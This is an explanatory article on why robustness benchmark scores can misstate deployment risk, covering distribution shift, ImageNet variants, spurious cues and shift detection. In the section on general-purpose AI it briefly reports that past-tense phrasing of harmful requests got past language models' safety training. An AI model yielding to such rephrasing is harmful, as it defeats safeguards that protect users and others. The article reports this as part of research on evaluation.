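# The gap between robustness benchmark data and deployment data

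## What a robustness assessment measures and how it can miss deployment risk

A machine-learning model learns from examples to do a task such as sorting photographs, finding tumours in tissue slides or answering questions. Before anyone relies on the model, its developers or an outside auditor usually test it on a benchmark, a set of inputs with known correct answers, and count its errors. In a robustness assessment, they deliberately include changed or difficult inputs, such as blurred images, misspelt questions or scans from another hospital, to see how well performance holds up. People then use the result to judge how much error or harm to expect once the model is in use. That judgement can be wrong because the inputs in real use may differ from those in the benchmark.

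*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes a model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The model had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the retinal photographs because staff had taken them in poor lighting.

### Risk as an average

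Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number for how bad the model's output is on that case. Let $P$ be the benchmark distribution, meaning the process that produces the test inputs and their correct answers, and let $Q$ be the deployment distribution, the process that produces the inputs and correct answers the system meets in use. The risk of a model is its average loss over one of these distributions:

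$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over every case the distribution can produce, weighted by how often each case occurs. Testers can't run a model on every possible case, so they average the loss over the $n$ cases they have. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains in *Environment and Distribution Shift* that this finite average approximates the risk over the distribution the cases came from. A larger benchmark therefore gives a better estimate of $R_P$ but does not bring $R_P$ closer to $R_Q$.

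The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk equal to the error rate. This is often too crude, because two models with the same error rate can carry quite different risks. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, discuss the vision system of a self-driving car, where overlooking a pedestrian on the road ahead matters more than overlooking one somewhere the car cannot drive.

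Now take a camera model that gets 2% of day images and 20% of night images wrong, and count every error equally. If 90% of the benchmark's images show daytime, the benchmark error is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%.$$

Install the camera at a site where half of the images come at night, and the error becomes

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 11\%.$$

That is nearly three times the benchmark figure. The model is the same and does no worse at night than it did in the test, so the increase comes entirely from the different mix of conditions.

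Schwerdtner and colleagues calculate deployment risk this way. They split the environment into scenarios such as rain, fog or an attack on the input, estimate the loss in each, and add up the losses with a weight for each scenario. With the separate figures, someone considering a new site can change the weights without running the model again, which isn't possible with a benchmark report that gives only the 3.8%.

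### The data gap and the risk gap

The data gap is the difference between $P$ and $Q$. The risk gap is $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$, the difference the change makes to a particular model. For the camera the risk gap is 7.2 percentage points, and it is a product of two factors:

$$(0.5 - 0.1) \times (20\% - 2\%) = 7.2 \text{ points}$$

The risk gap is the product of two factors: the data gap, which is a 40-point rise in the share of night images, and how much higher the model's error rate is at night than by day. If either factor is zero, so is the risk gap. A model with a 5% error rate both by day and by night would have a 5% error rate at every site, however dark. But if a model failed on almost every night image, a few extra hours of darkness would raise its overall error rate considerably.

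Researchers do not always distinguish the difference in risk from the statistical distance between the two distributions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) offers both as ways to define "distribution shift". Using one term for both is a problem because either can change without the other, and there is good evidence that this happens.

The clearest case comes from *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026), which tested a fixed model that labels patches of tissue as tumour or normal. Three hospitals that shared one type of scanner served as the reference, and two others, each with a different scanner, represented new places of use. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital, always half tumour and half normal, and measured how far each batch lay from the reference data.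 On two of the distance measures, both new hospitals were about 25 times as far away as ordinary batches from the reference hospitals. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), fell by about 0.25 at the first new hospital. At the second it rose by 0.03 to 0.05, even though that hospital was about twice as far from the reference data as the first on one measure, the Mahalanobis distance. With one model and two new sites, the experiment can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the risk gap can't be inferred from the data gap alone.

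Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found something similar over time. They followed a classifier for 14 conditions across 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, collected before and after COVID-19 arrived. The pandemic changed the images enough for a statistical test to detect the shift, though with a delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed roughly level. That result calls for some caution, because an average can stay level while the scores behind it change. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the aggregate scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. Risk is also an average, so it can remain stable even if the model has become worse for one group of patients.

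Harmless shifts do not seem to be limited to medicine. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for models that make predictions from tables of data. Their 14 datasets include both harmless and harmful shifts, and they note that a monitor that only compares input distributions can raise false alarms on the harmless ones.

Conversely, a change that a human reader would hardly notice can sharply lower a model's score. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how language models respond when a question is rewritten without changing its meaning, for instance by paraphrasing it or adding typos or stray spaces. For two open-weight models on one programming benchmark and one school mathematics benchmark, the combined changes lowered the score by 21 to 24 points in three of the four pairings and raised it by about one point in the fourth. The effect of the same family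 of small edits therefore depended on the model and the task, as the second factor in the camera calculation would suggest.

*Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift, notes that without further assumptions, a shift in the data can degrade performance to any degree, although in practice data shift constantly and the changes are often benign. Predicting the effect of a shift therefore requires assumptions, usually about which part of the distribution has changed.

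### Three kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs $x$ and answers $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers for a given input and $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs for a given answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes but the correct label for each input does not. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs on photographs and then has to classify cartoons, where a drawn cat should still be labeled a cat.

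Label shift is a change in $P(y)$, the frequency of each answer, while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. For example, during a flu epidemic a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu causes the same fever and cough as before.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States.

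The camera's move to a darker site is a covariate shift if the right answer for each image stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) separately lists a narrower category that also fits, sub-population shift, in which the data consist of several groups and only the groups' proportions change. The figure of 11% holds only if night images at the site resemble night images in the benchmark. If the site has no street lamps, the 20% may not carry over, and this can't be detected from the day/night proportions.

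How much the classification matters is debatable. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that the decision to raise an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, not on whether it is covariate or label shift. That seems right for alarms. The kind of shift matters more for estimating risk, because it determines what can be learned from the inputs alone. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example of concept shift, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. A previously perfect classifier would then be wrong every time, and inspecting the pictures could not show that anything had changed.

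### Wrong estimates and incomplete ones

So far every kind of image at the site also appeared in the benchmark. Suppose now that 5% of the site's images show fog, that the benchmark contained no fog, and that day and night share the remaining 95% equally. The kinds of image that the testers covered contribute

$$0.475 \times 2\% + 0.475 \times 20\% = 10.45\%.$$

Fog contributes 5% times its error rate, which nobody has measured and which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The error at the site is therefore between 10.45% and 15.45%. The benchmark results fit every value in that range equally well, so the error is not identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

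The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Fog lies in the support of $Q$ but outside the support of $P$. If a share $u$ of deployment inputs falls outside the benchmark's support and the loss on any one case can run from 0 to $L_{\max}$, the deployment risk has an unresolved range of width $u \times L_{\max}$. A million more day and night images would not narrow that range, but testing in fog or making a defensible assumption would. For example, if engineers could show that the model does no worse in fog than at night, the upper end would fall from 15.45% to 11.45%. If an error in fog does ten times the damage of an ordinary error, the upper end rises to the equivalent of about 60 ordinary errors per hundred images, most of them from the 5% of inputs that nobody tested.

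The benchmark's 3.8% is therefore inaccurate to the extent that the testers covered the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. It also leaves out any kinds of input that the site produces but the testers never tested.

If the deployment proportions are known, importance weighting can correct a wrong estimate. It weights each test result by that kind of case's share of deployment data divided by its share of the benchmark. For the site with equal shares of day and night and no fog, each day image gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each night image a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and the weighted average is the correct 11%. For fog, the weight would be $0.05/0$. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this weight "should be infinity", but the benchmark has no fog results to apply it to. The same textbook mentions a face detector that did well on all benchmarks but failed on close-ups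 in which the face filled the whole image. Its training data had contained no such pictures.

### Robustness to a stated range of change

A robustness score concerns changed inputs, but robustness is always robustness to particular changes. Freiesleben and Grote define it with four parts: what should stay stable (here the model's performance), what varies (here the data), which changes are permitted, and how much performance may move. This last part, the tolerance, depends on the use. They would allow a clinical model far less than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adopt this definition and warn that robustness is hard to assess in practice when nobody has specified the range of changes.

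One of the scores they describe divides a model's accuracy on changed data by its accuracy on the original data. For the camera, with nightfall as the change, that gives $80/98 \approx 0.82$. The number is the same whether the camera goes to a site with 10% night images or one with 50%, and it has no bearing on fog. Schwerdtner and colleagues raise a related objection to another common measure, the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the model err. That measure leaves out how likely the change is and how much damage the error does, and deployment risk depends on both. A score without its range, then, can't be read as a deployment risk, and even with the range one still needs the frequencies. (Benchmarks differ widely in the changes they cover.)

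### The evaluation gap in general-purpose AI

An engineer can at least try to list the conditions a road camera will meet, but a language model takes whatever its users type, so the list of possible inputs has no obvious end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

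Some of the reasons Bengio and colleagues give match the faults described above. Testers cannot anticipate every way a general-purpose system may fail, which is the fog problem. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another reason is that many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice question. This problem is unrelated to the difference between $P$ and $Q$. The loss scores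 the wrong thing, so reweighting the test cases will not help.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) also describes both a wrong mix and missing kinds. Organisations can test only a subset of the tasks a system will face, and real tasks tend to be more complex and varied than test items. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analyses 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. The problem therefore occurs in all three fields, but documented cases are not a random sample, so we cannot infer from them how common it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between test results and real-world harm as an unsolved problem, partly because real tasks often have fuzzy objectives and outcomes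 that are hard to measure. The loss $L$ is difficult even to write down for such tasks, so $R_Q$ is uncertain after deployment as well as before it.

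## How robustness benchmarks choose their data

Nobody can draw test cases from a system's deployment distribution before the system is in use. People who build robustness benchmarks therefore need another rule for producing inputs that differ from ordinary test data, and that rule limits which data gaps their scores can reflect. Researchers developed most of the current rules on image classifiers, usually with ImageNet, a widely used dataset of labelled web photographs.

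### Artificial corruptions

The easiest way to get changed inputs is to corrupt images that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to ImageNet to create ImageNet-C. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression. They don't change what the image shows, so nobody has to label it again, and the tester knows exactly what changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose everyday corruptions and left out the worst-case changes that an attacker would search for. They found that relative robustness had barely changed between AlexNet, from 2012, and the later ResNet family, although ResNets are far more accurate on clean photographs.

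ImageNet-C contains only the corruptions its builders chose to program. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has three kinds of noise and four of blur, but no rotated or shifted images and none in which something hides part of the object. Adding more corruptions would help only up to a point, because many real changes, such as a different arrangement of the scene, can't be produced by a formula. An average over corruptions also doesn't reflect how often each one occurs at a particular site, and the camera calculation depended on those frequencies.

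### Re-collected test sets

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a test set of unaltered photographs collected by repeating the procedure that had produced the original ImageNet test set. The photographs came from Flickr, like the originals, and from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 candidate images and marked the ones that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then sampled 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

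Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the old one. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. Chance can't explain the drop, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point either way. Overuse of the old test set doesn't seem to explain it either. If years of tuning against the same images had made models fit those images in particular, the newest models should have lost the most. But the ranking of models barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

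Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals, and showed that small changes in how images are selected can have this effect. They built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the images that workers had selected most often, 3 points lower on the set with a selection frequency cut-off of 70%, and 12 points lower on the matched set. The selection rule therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range across all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

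It was still unclear why a set matched on selection frequency should be harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. The kept coins have the same record as the trick coins, but each still has only a half chance of landing heads on the next flip. Ten workers' votes on a photograph are a similarly small, noisy sample. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered their images for clarity, while the new Flickr candidates were a mixed lot. A candidate with a score of 0.75 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to have scored too high by chance.

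In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues work out how much of the unfiltered pool leaks in. With $n$ workers per image, the matched set is a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is an image's true selection frequency, the two $p$ terms are the distributions of $s$ in the original test set and in the candidate pool, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of those distributions. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 10/14 of the matched set, or 71%, has the intended distribution, and the other 29% looks like the candidate pool. Forty workers would raise the share with the intended distribution to 91%.

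Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new workers about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas earlier measurements had been slightly higher for ImageNetV2. Correcting for this difference reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. The 3.6 figure depends on a fitted statistical model. Two simpler corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, though Engstrom and colleagues expect both to correct too little. The slope also fell from 1.1 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens the evidence that each point gained on the original test brings more than a point on ImageNetV2.

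Researchers agree that models do worse on the ImageNetV2 photographs, but disagree about why. Most of the drop seems to come from less recognisable images, which were let in by noisy measurements when the new photographs were matched to ImageNet. Only a small part could come from collecting ImageNet a second time. The same problem could arise if a hospital gathered new scans and matched them to a benchmark using a noisy rating of image quality.

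### From corruptions to natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to check whether robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to changes in real photographs. If it did, benchmarks built from artificial corruptions, which are easier to make, would be enough.

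They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy, since a better model usually does better on shifted images too. For each shift they fitted a curve $\beta$ through the standard models, giving the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

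For example, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts 68.6% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 80% on ImageNet. If the model reaches 71% instead, it has an effective robustness of 2.4 points, even though its accuracy still dropped by 9 points.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). For resistance to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. ImageNetV2 may be a poor measure, given what Engstrom and colleagues found about it, but Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts. Single corruptions were not much better predictors. Robustness to brightness changes and blur correlated more closely with robustness to some natural shifts than the other corruptions did, yet models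 trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial robustness to new datasets.

Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always help, and the gains were small. In the best case, it cut the ImageNetV2 drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. On ImageNet-R, however, which shows paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, combining two methods that train on artificially altered images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. So some artificial changes do prepare a model for some natural ones, but an average score on corruptions is a poor way to identify them.

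### Splits by hospital, place and time

A benchmark can also use changes that occurred in the world. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten such datasets. A model might be trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, or trained on wildlife camera pictures from some locations and tested on pictures from new ones. For satellite images, the test pictures come from later years. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews such benchmarks and notes that large gaps remained on WILDS even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks.

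These splits are more realistic than blurred photographs, but the tester can't control what changes. A different hospital may have a different scanner, staining process and mix of patients, all at once, and the tester can't tell from the hospital's name which difference hurt performance. A held-out hospital is also only one of the hospitals where someone might install the system. Performance moved in opposite directions at Guan and Zhou's two new hospitals, so even the direction of the change can depend on which hospital is held out.

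Splits of this kind can also be more alike than their varied subjects suggest. According to the same 2026 review, the NICO++ paper, which introduced a benchmark of 200,000 images, measured the covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found that the datasets covered only a narrow range.

### Accuracy on the line

Despite these differences in construction, models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are often more accurate on shifted data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the two accuracies against each other for many models and found that the points fall near a single line. This held for variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and for satellite and wildlife pictures from WILDS. Model design, training time and the amount of training data made little difference to this relation. It was weaker for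 some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the WILDS tissue slides.

Recht and colleagues had already sketched how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty $\tau$ and every model a skill $s$, and let the chance of a right answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a model's accuracy on that set is

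$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

For two test sets, eliminating $s$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

The slope and intercept depend only on the test sets, so every model lies on the same line. If two sets have equal spread and the second is harder by enough to make the intercept −0.5, a model that scores 90% on the first set scores 78% on the second, and a model that scores 70% scores 51%, so the better model stays ahead and loses fewer points.

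Recht and colleagues present this sketch as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation, but it helps show what the line can be used for. Wherever the line holds, the ordinary benchmark is enough to choose the best of several models. Estimating the deployment error also requires knowing where the line runs, which takes labelled deployment data for at least a few models. The sketch assumes that an image which is hard for one model is hard for all of them.

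### When the benchmark leaves misleading cues in place

That assumption fails when models rely on different cues. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical habits as known examples.

Researchers have developed many training methods for helping models cope with new sources of data, often by discouraging reliance on spurious cues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a test bed with seven datasets and nine algorithms, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised methods. One possible explanation is that spurious cues rarely matter much. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain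 Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose instead that the benchmarks seldom contain a shift in which the cue does harm, so ignoring it doesn't improve a model's score.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can score well by looking for the tube, but it will then miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

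Some invented numbers show when a benchmark would catch this. Let half of the patients be ill, and let the tube agree with the diagnosis in 90% of the benchmark's images. A model that looks only at the tube gets 90%, and a model that looks only at the lungs gets 85% everywhere. Now let a model follow the tube on a share $w$ of images and the lungs on the rest:

- On the benchmark its accuracy is $85 + 5w$ percent.
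- At a second hospital, where the tube agrees with the diagnosis in 88% of images, it is $85 + 3w$ percent.
- In an emergency department where no patient has a tube yet, the tube-only model calls everyone healthy and is right half the time, so the accuracy is $85 - 35w$ percent.

When the second hospital is the shifted test set, models with higher benchmark accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, and the model that relies entirely on the tube scores highest on both. In the emergency department, the ranking on shifted accuracy reverses, and that model scores lowest. A shifted test set reveals reliance on the tube only if the tube matches the diagnosis less than 85% of the time, which is the accuracy a model can reach using the lungs.

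*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a benchmark can test reliance on spurious cues only if, in the shifted data, the link between the non-causal cue and the answer reverses or the cue's signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions of this kind, ordinary and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. A benchmark that shows such a correlation therefore fails as a test of reliance on spurious cues. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS showed it.

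A benchmark can be designed to meet the condition. In Colored MNIST, as *OoD Bench* (2022) describes it, the makers coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicts the label, then flipped the relation in another part of the data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy where the relation held and did badly where it was flipped. Most of that difference disappeared when the training data also included a group with the flipped relation, so the results of even a well-made test of this sort depend on what the model saw in training. Clean reversals are rarer in natural data than in constructed data, and *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

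Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line can come from pooling different kinds of shifted examples. Its appearance in so many real datasets is usually taken as evidence that harmful cues are rare in practice, but pooling could also explain it. Their method, OODSelect, searches the pool for subsets in which the line does not hold, and it finds them in widely used benchmarks. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, so it is important whether the images in them have something in common, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that they do.

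The older benchmarks have a more modest defence. At the second hospital, a model that uses the tube does make fewer errors, and a benchmark showing the line would predict that correctly. The Stanford article acknowledges that ordinary benchmarking works well most of the time. The objection seems right about what these benchmarks can show about cues, but it is weaker for someone with good reason to think the cues won't change.

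The test also works in only one direction, because the lack of a positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and on the benchmark doesn't guarantee that the benchmark probes the cue its builders had in mind. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make this correlation negative. Looking at which models fail may be more informative. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which studies systems that detect faked inputs, observes that a change of conditions hurts almost any model, while a broken shortcut hurts only the models that had learned it.

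### Controlled shifts in driving and robotics

Recent benchmarks try to combine real data with a known axis of change. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where road users will move next. It gives each of about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data a value along a chosen axis, then holds back one end of the range for testing and uses the rest for training. One axis scores how much danger a scene poses to the car, and the most safety-relevant 15% of scenes become the test set.

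With a random split, average errors changed by about 1% or less on most measures. Holding back the safety-relevant scenes raised the rate of predicted collisions by 26% on average and the error in final position by 11%. When Navarro and colleagues held back unusual road layouts instead, the position error rose by 13% but collisions fell by 5%, probably because the held-out roads were mostly straight and simple. Whether the shift did harm therefore depended on the measure used, and so did how the models compared. AutoBot, the smallest of the four main models, had the fewest predicted collisions but was the worst at keeping its performance under shift.

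Re-splitting has two limitations. First, the models must be trained on the reduced data, so the result applies to a training recipe rather than the finished product, which would normally be trained on all the scenes. Second, a new split can't add scenes that are missing from the original recordings. Navarro and colleagues say that their three axes don't cover every possible shift, and that driving datasets of this type generally lack information on weather and time of day.

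In simulation, benchmark builders can add conditions that nobody recorded. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) takes a standard set of tabletop tasks for robot arms and applies 22 changes before the robot starts and 20 while it is working, such as moving the target or blocking the camera. The 17 control systems tested succeeded in 64% to 98.5% of the unchanged tasks. Changes during the task lowered their success rates by 26.5 percentage points on average and altered their ranking. For example, FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% versus 93.3%) but less often under changes during the task (70.1% versus 73.8%).

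Success rates fell most when changes were combined. One system succeeded 87.5% of the time under a change to the task conditions and 99.2% under a change to the surroundings. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 87% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.9% of the time. Four other systems scored between 9% and 13%. The choice of tasks may partly explain why these scores are so close, since the evaluation used only eight. Still, the result suggests that multiplying or averaging separate robustness scores is an unreliable way to predict performance at a site where several things change together.

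### What one metric says about another

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes how a Stanford laboratory tested whether work on any one of these benchmarks makes a model more reliable in general. The laboratory took more than 500 models that classified animals, tumour images and land use, and scored each one on five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of inputs far from the training data, how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and resistance to tampering.

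Almost every change to the training improved one score and left the others roughly unchanged. For example, adding edited copies of images helped on slightly different data but gave no clear benefit in recognising alien inputs. The researchers infer that real-world performance, which they did not measure, might not improve either. The exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of data and then from the task at hand. It raised every reliability score except the one on familiar data, which fell slightly.

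If scores transfer so poorly, the choice of what to vary matters. Groh (2022) argues in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* that the standard vocabulary is little help with this choice. Terms such as covariate shift describe how two datasets differ once someone has both. Groh calls such differences a symptom and uses "context shift" for the meaningful changes in how people create, collect and select the data. These changes can come from biased selection, deliberate tampering or the passage of time.

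The practical advice is to ask who the task is for, when and where it takes place, why people do it and how they measure the result, and then to vary those things in the benchmark. One audit did this with skin colour, testing commercial systems that guess gender from faces. The standard benchmarks consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. On a new benchmark, the error rate was below 1% for light-skinned men and as high as 35% for dark-skinned women. No dataset could show this difference until someone thought to consider skin colour. Groh acknowledges that context shift has a drawback, which is that it can't be reduced to a number as the distance between two datasets can.

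### Models from 2025 and 2026

The figures for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C come from image classifiers from 2020 and earlier, and there is no reason to expect current systems to lose the same number of points. More recent work still finds a difference between artificial and natural shifts. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data, and finds that most do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The robot results from 2026 show that a system can score high under familiar conditions and still do much worse under others.

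The training data has changed most. Holding out a hospital or a style of picture is meant to test a model on data unlike anything it has seen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard protocol doesn't address pre-trained models, which may already have seen data from the supposedly unseen domain. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* asks whether recent gains on these benchmarks come from better methods or from stronger pre-training. Broad pre-training helps in deployment if it covers the deployment data too, but if it covers only the benchmark data, the measured gap will be too small.

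The problem of cues also arises with language models, in a different form. Salaudeen and colleagues found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a dataset of two million public comments from news sites. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) tests for them in mathematics by adding one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem and recording the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 81% counts as 10%. Like ImageNet-C, this test is easy to run and precise. But corruption scores only weakly predicted natural robustness for images, so a good result on these edited problems would need checking against real questions before anyone relied on it.

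## Measuring how far benchmark data lie from deployment data

Benchmark builders have to guess what inputs a system will receive in deployment. Once the system is installed, its operators can collect real inputs and check the guess. These inputs are usually unlabelled, because someone would have to pay a radiologist or an annotator to label them. Operators can still estimate how far apart the benchmark and deployment input distributions are, since this requires only unlabelled samples from each.

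### The classifier test

One way to compare the piles is to train a second model whose only task is to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Take the same number of inputs from each pile, and mark the benchmark inputs 0 and the deployment inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the mark.
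4. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. How near it must be depends on the number $n$ of inputs set aside. If both piles come from the same distribution, the accuracy roughly follows a bell curve with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. With 1,000 inputs, it would exceed 52.6% by chance only one time in twenty. With 100 inputs, that cut-off rises to 58.2%.

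In the earlier camera example, night images make up 10% of the benchmark and 50% of the site's images. If nothing else differs, the best classifier assigns day images to the benchmark and night images to the site, and is right on 90% of the benchmark images and 50% of the site images, or 70% overall. A tester can also look at the inputs that the classifier placed most confidently, and the features it relied on, to find out what has changed.

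A score near 50% doesn't prove that the piles match. The classifier may be too simple to find the difference, or $n$ may be too small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

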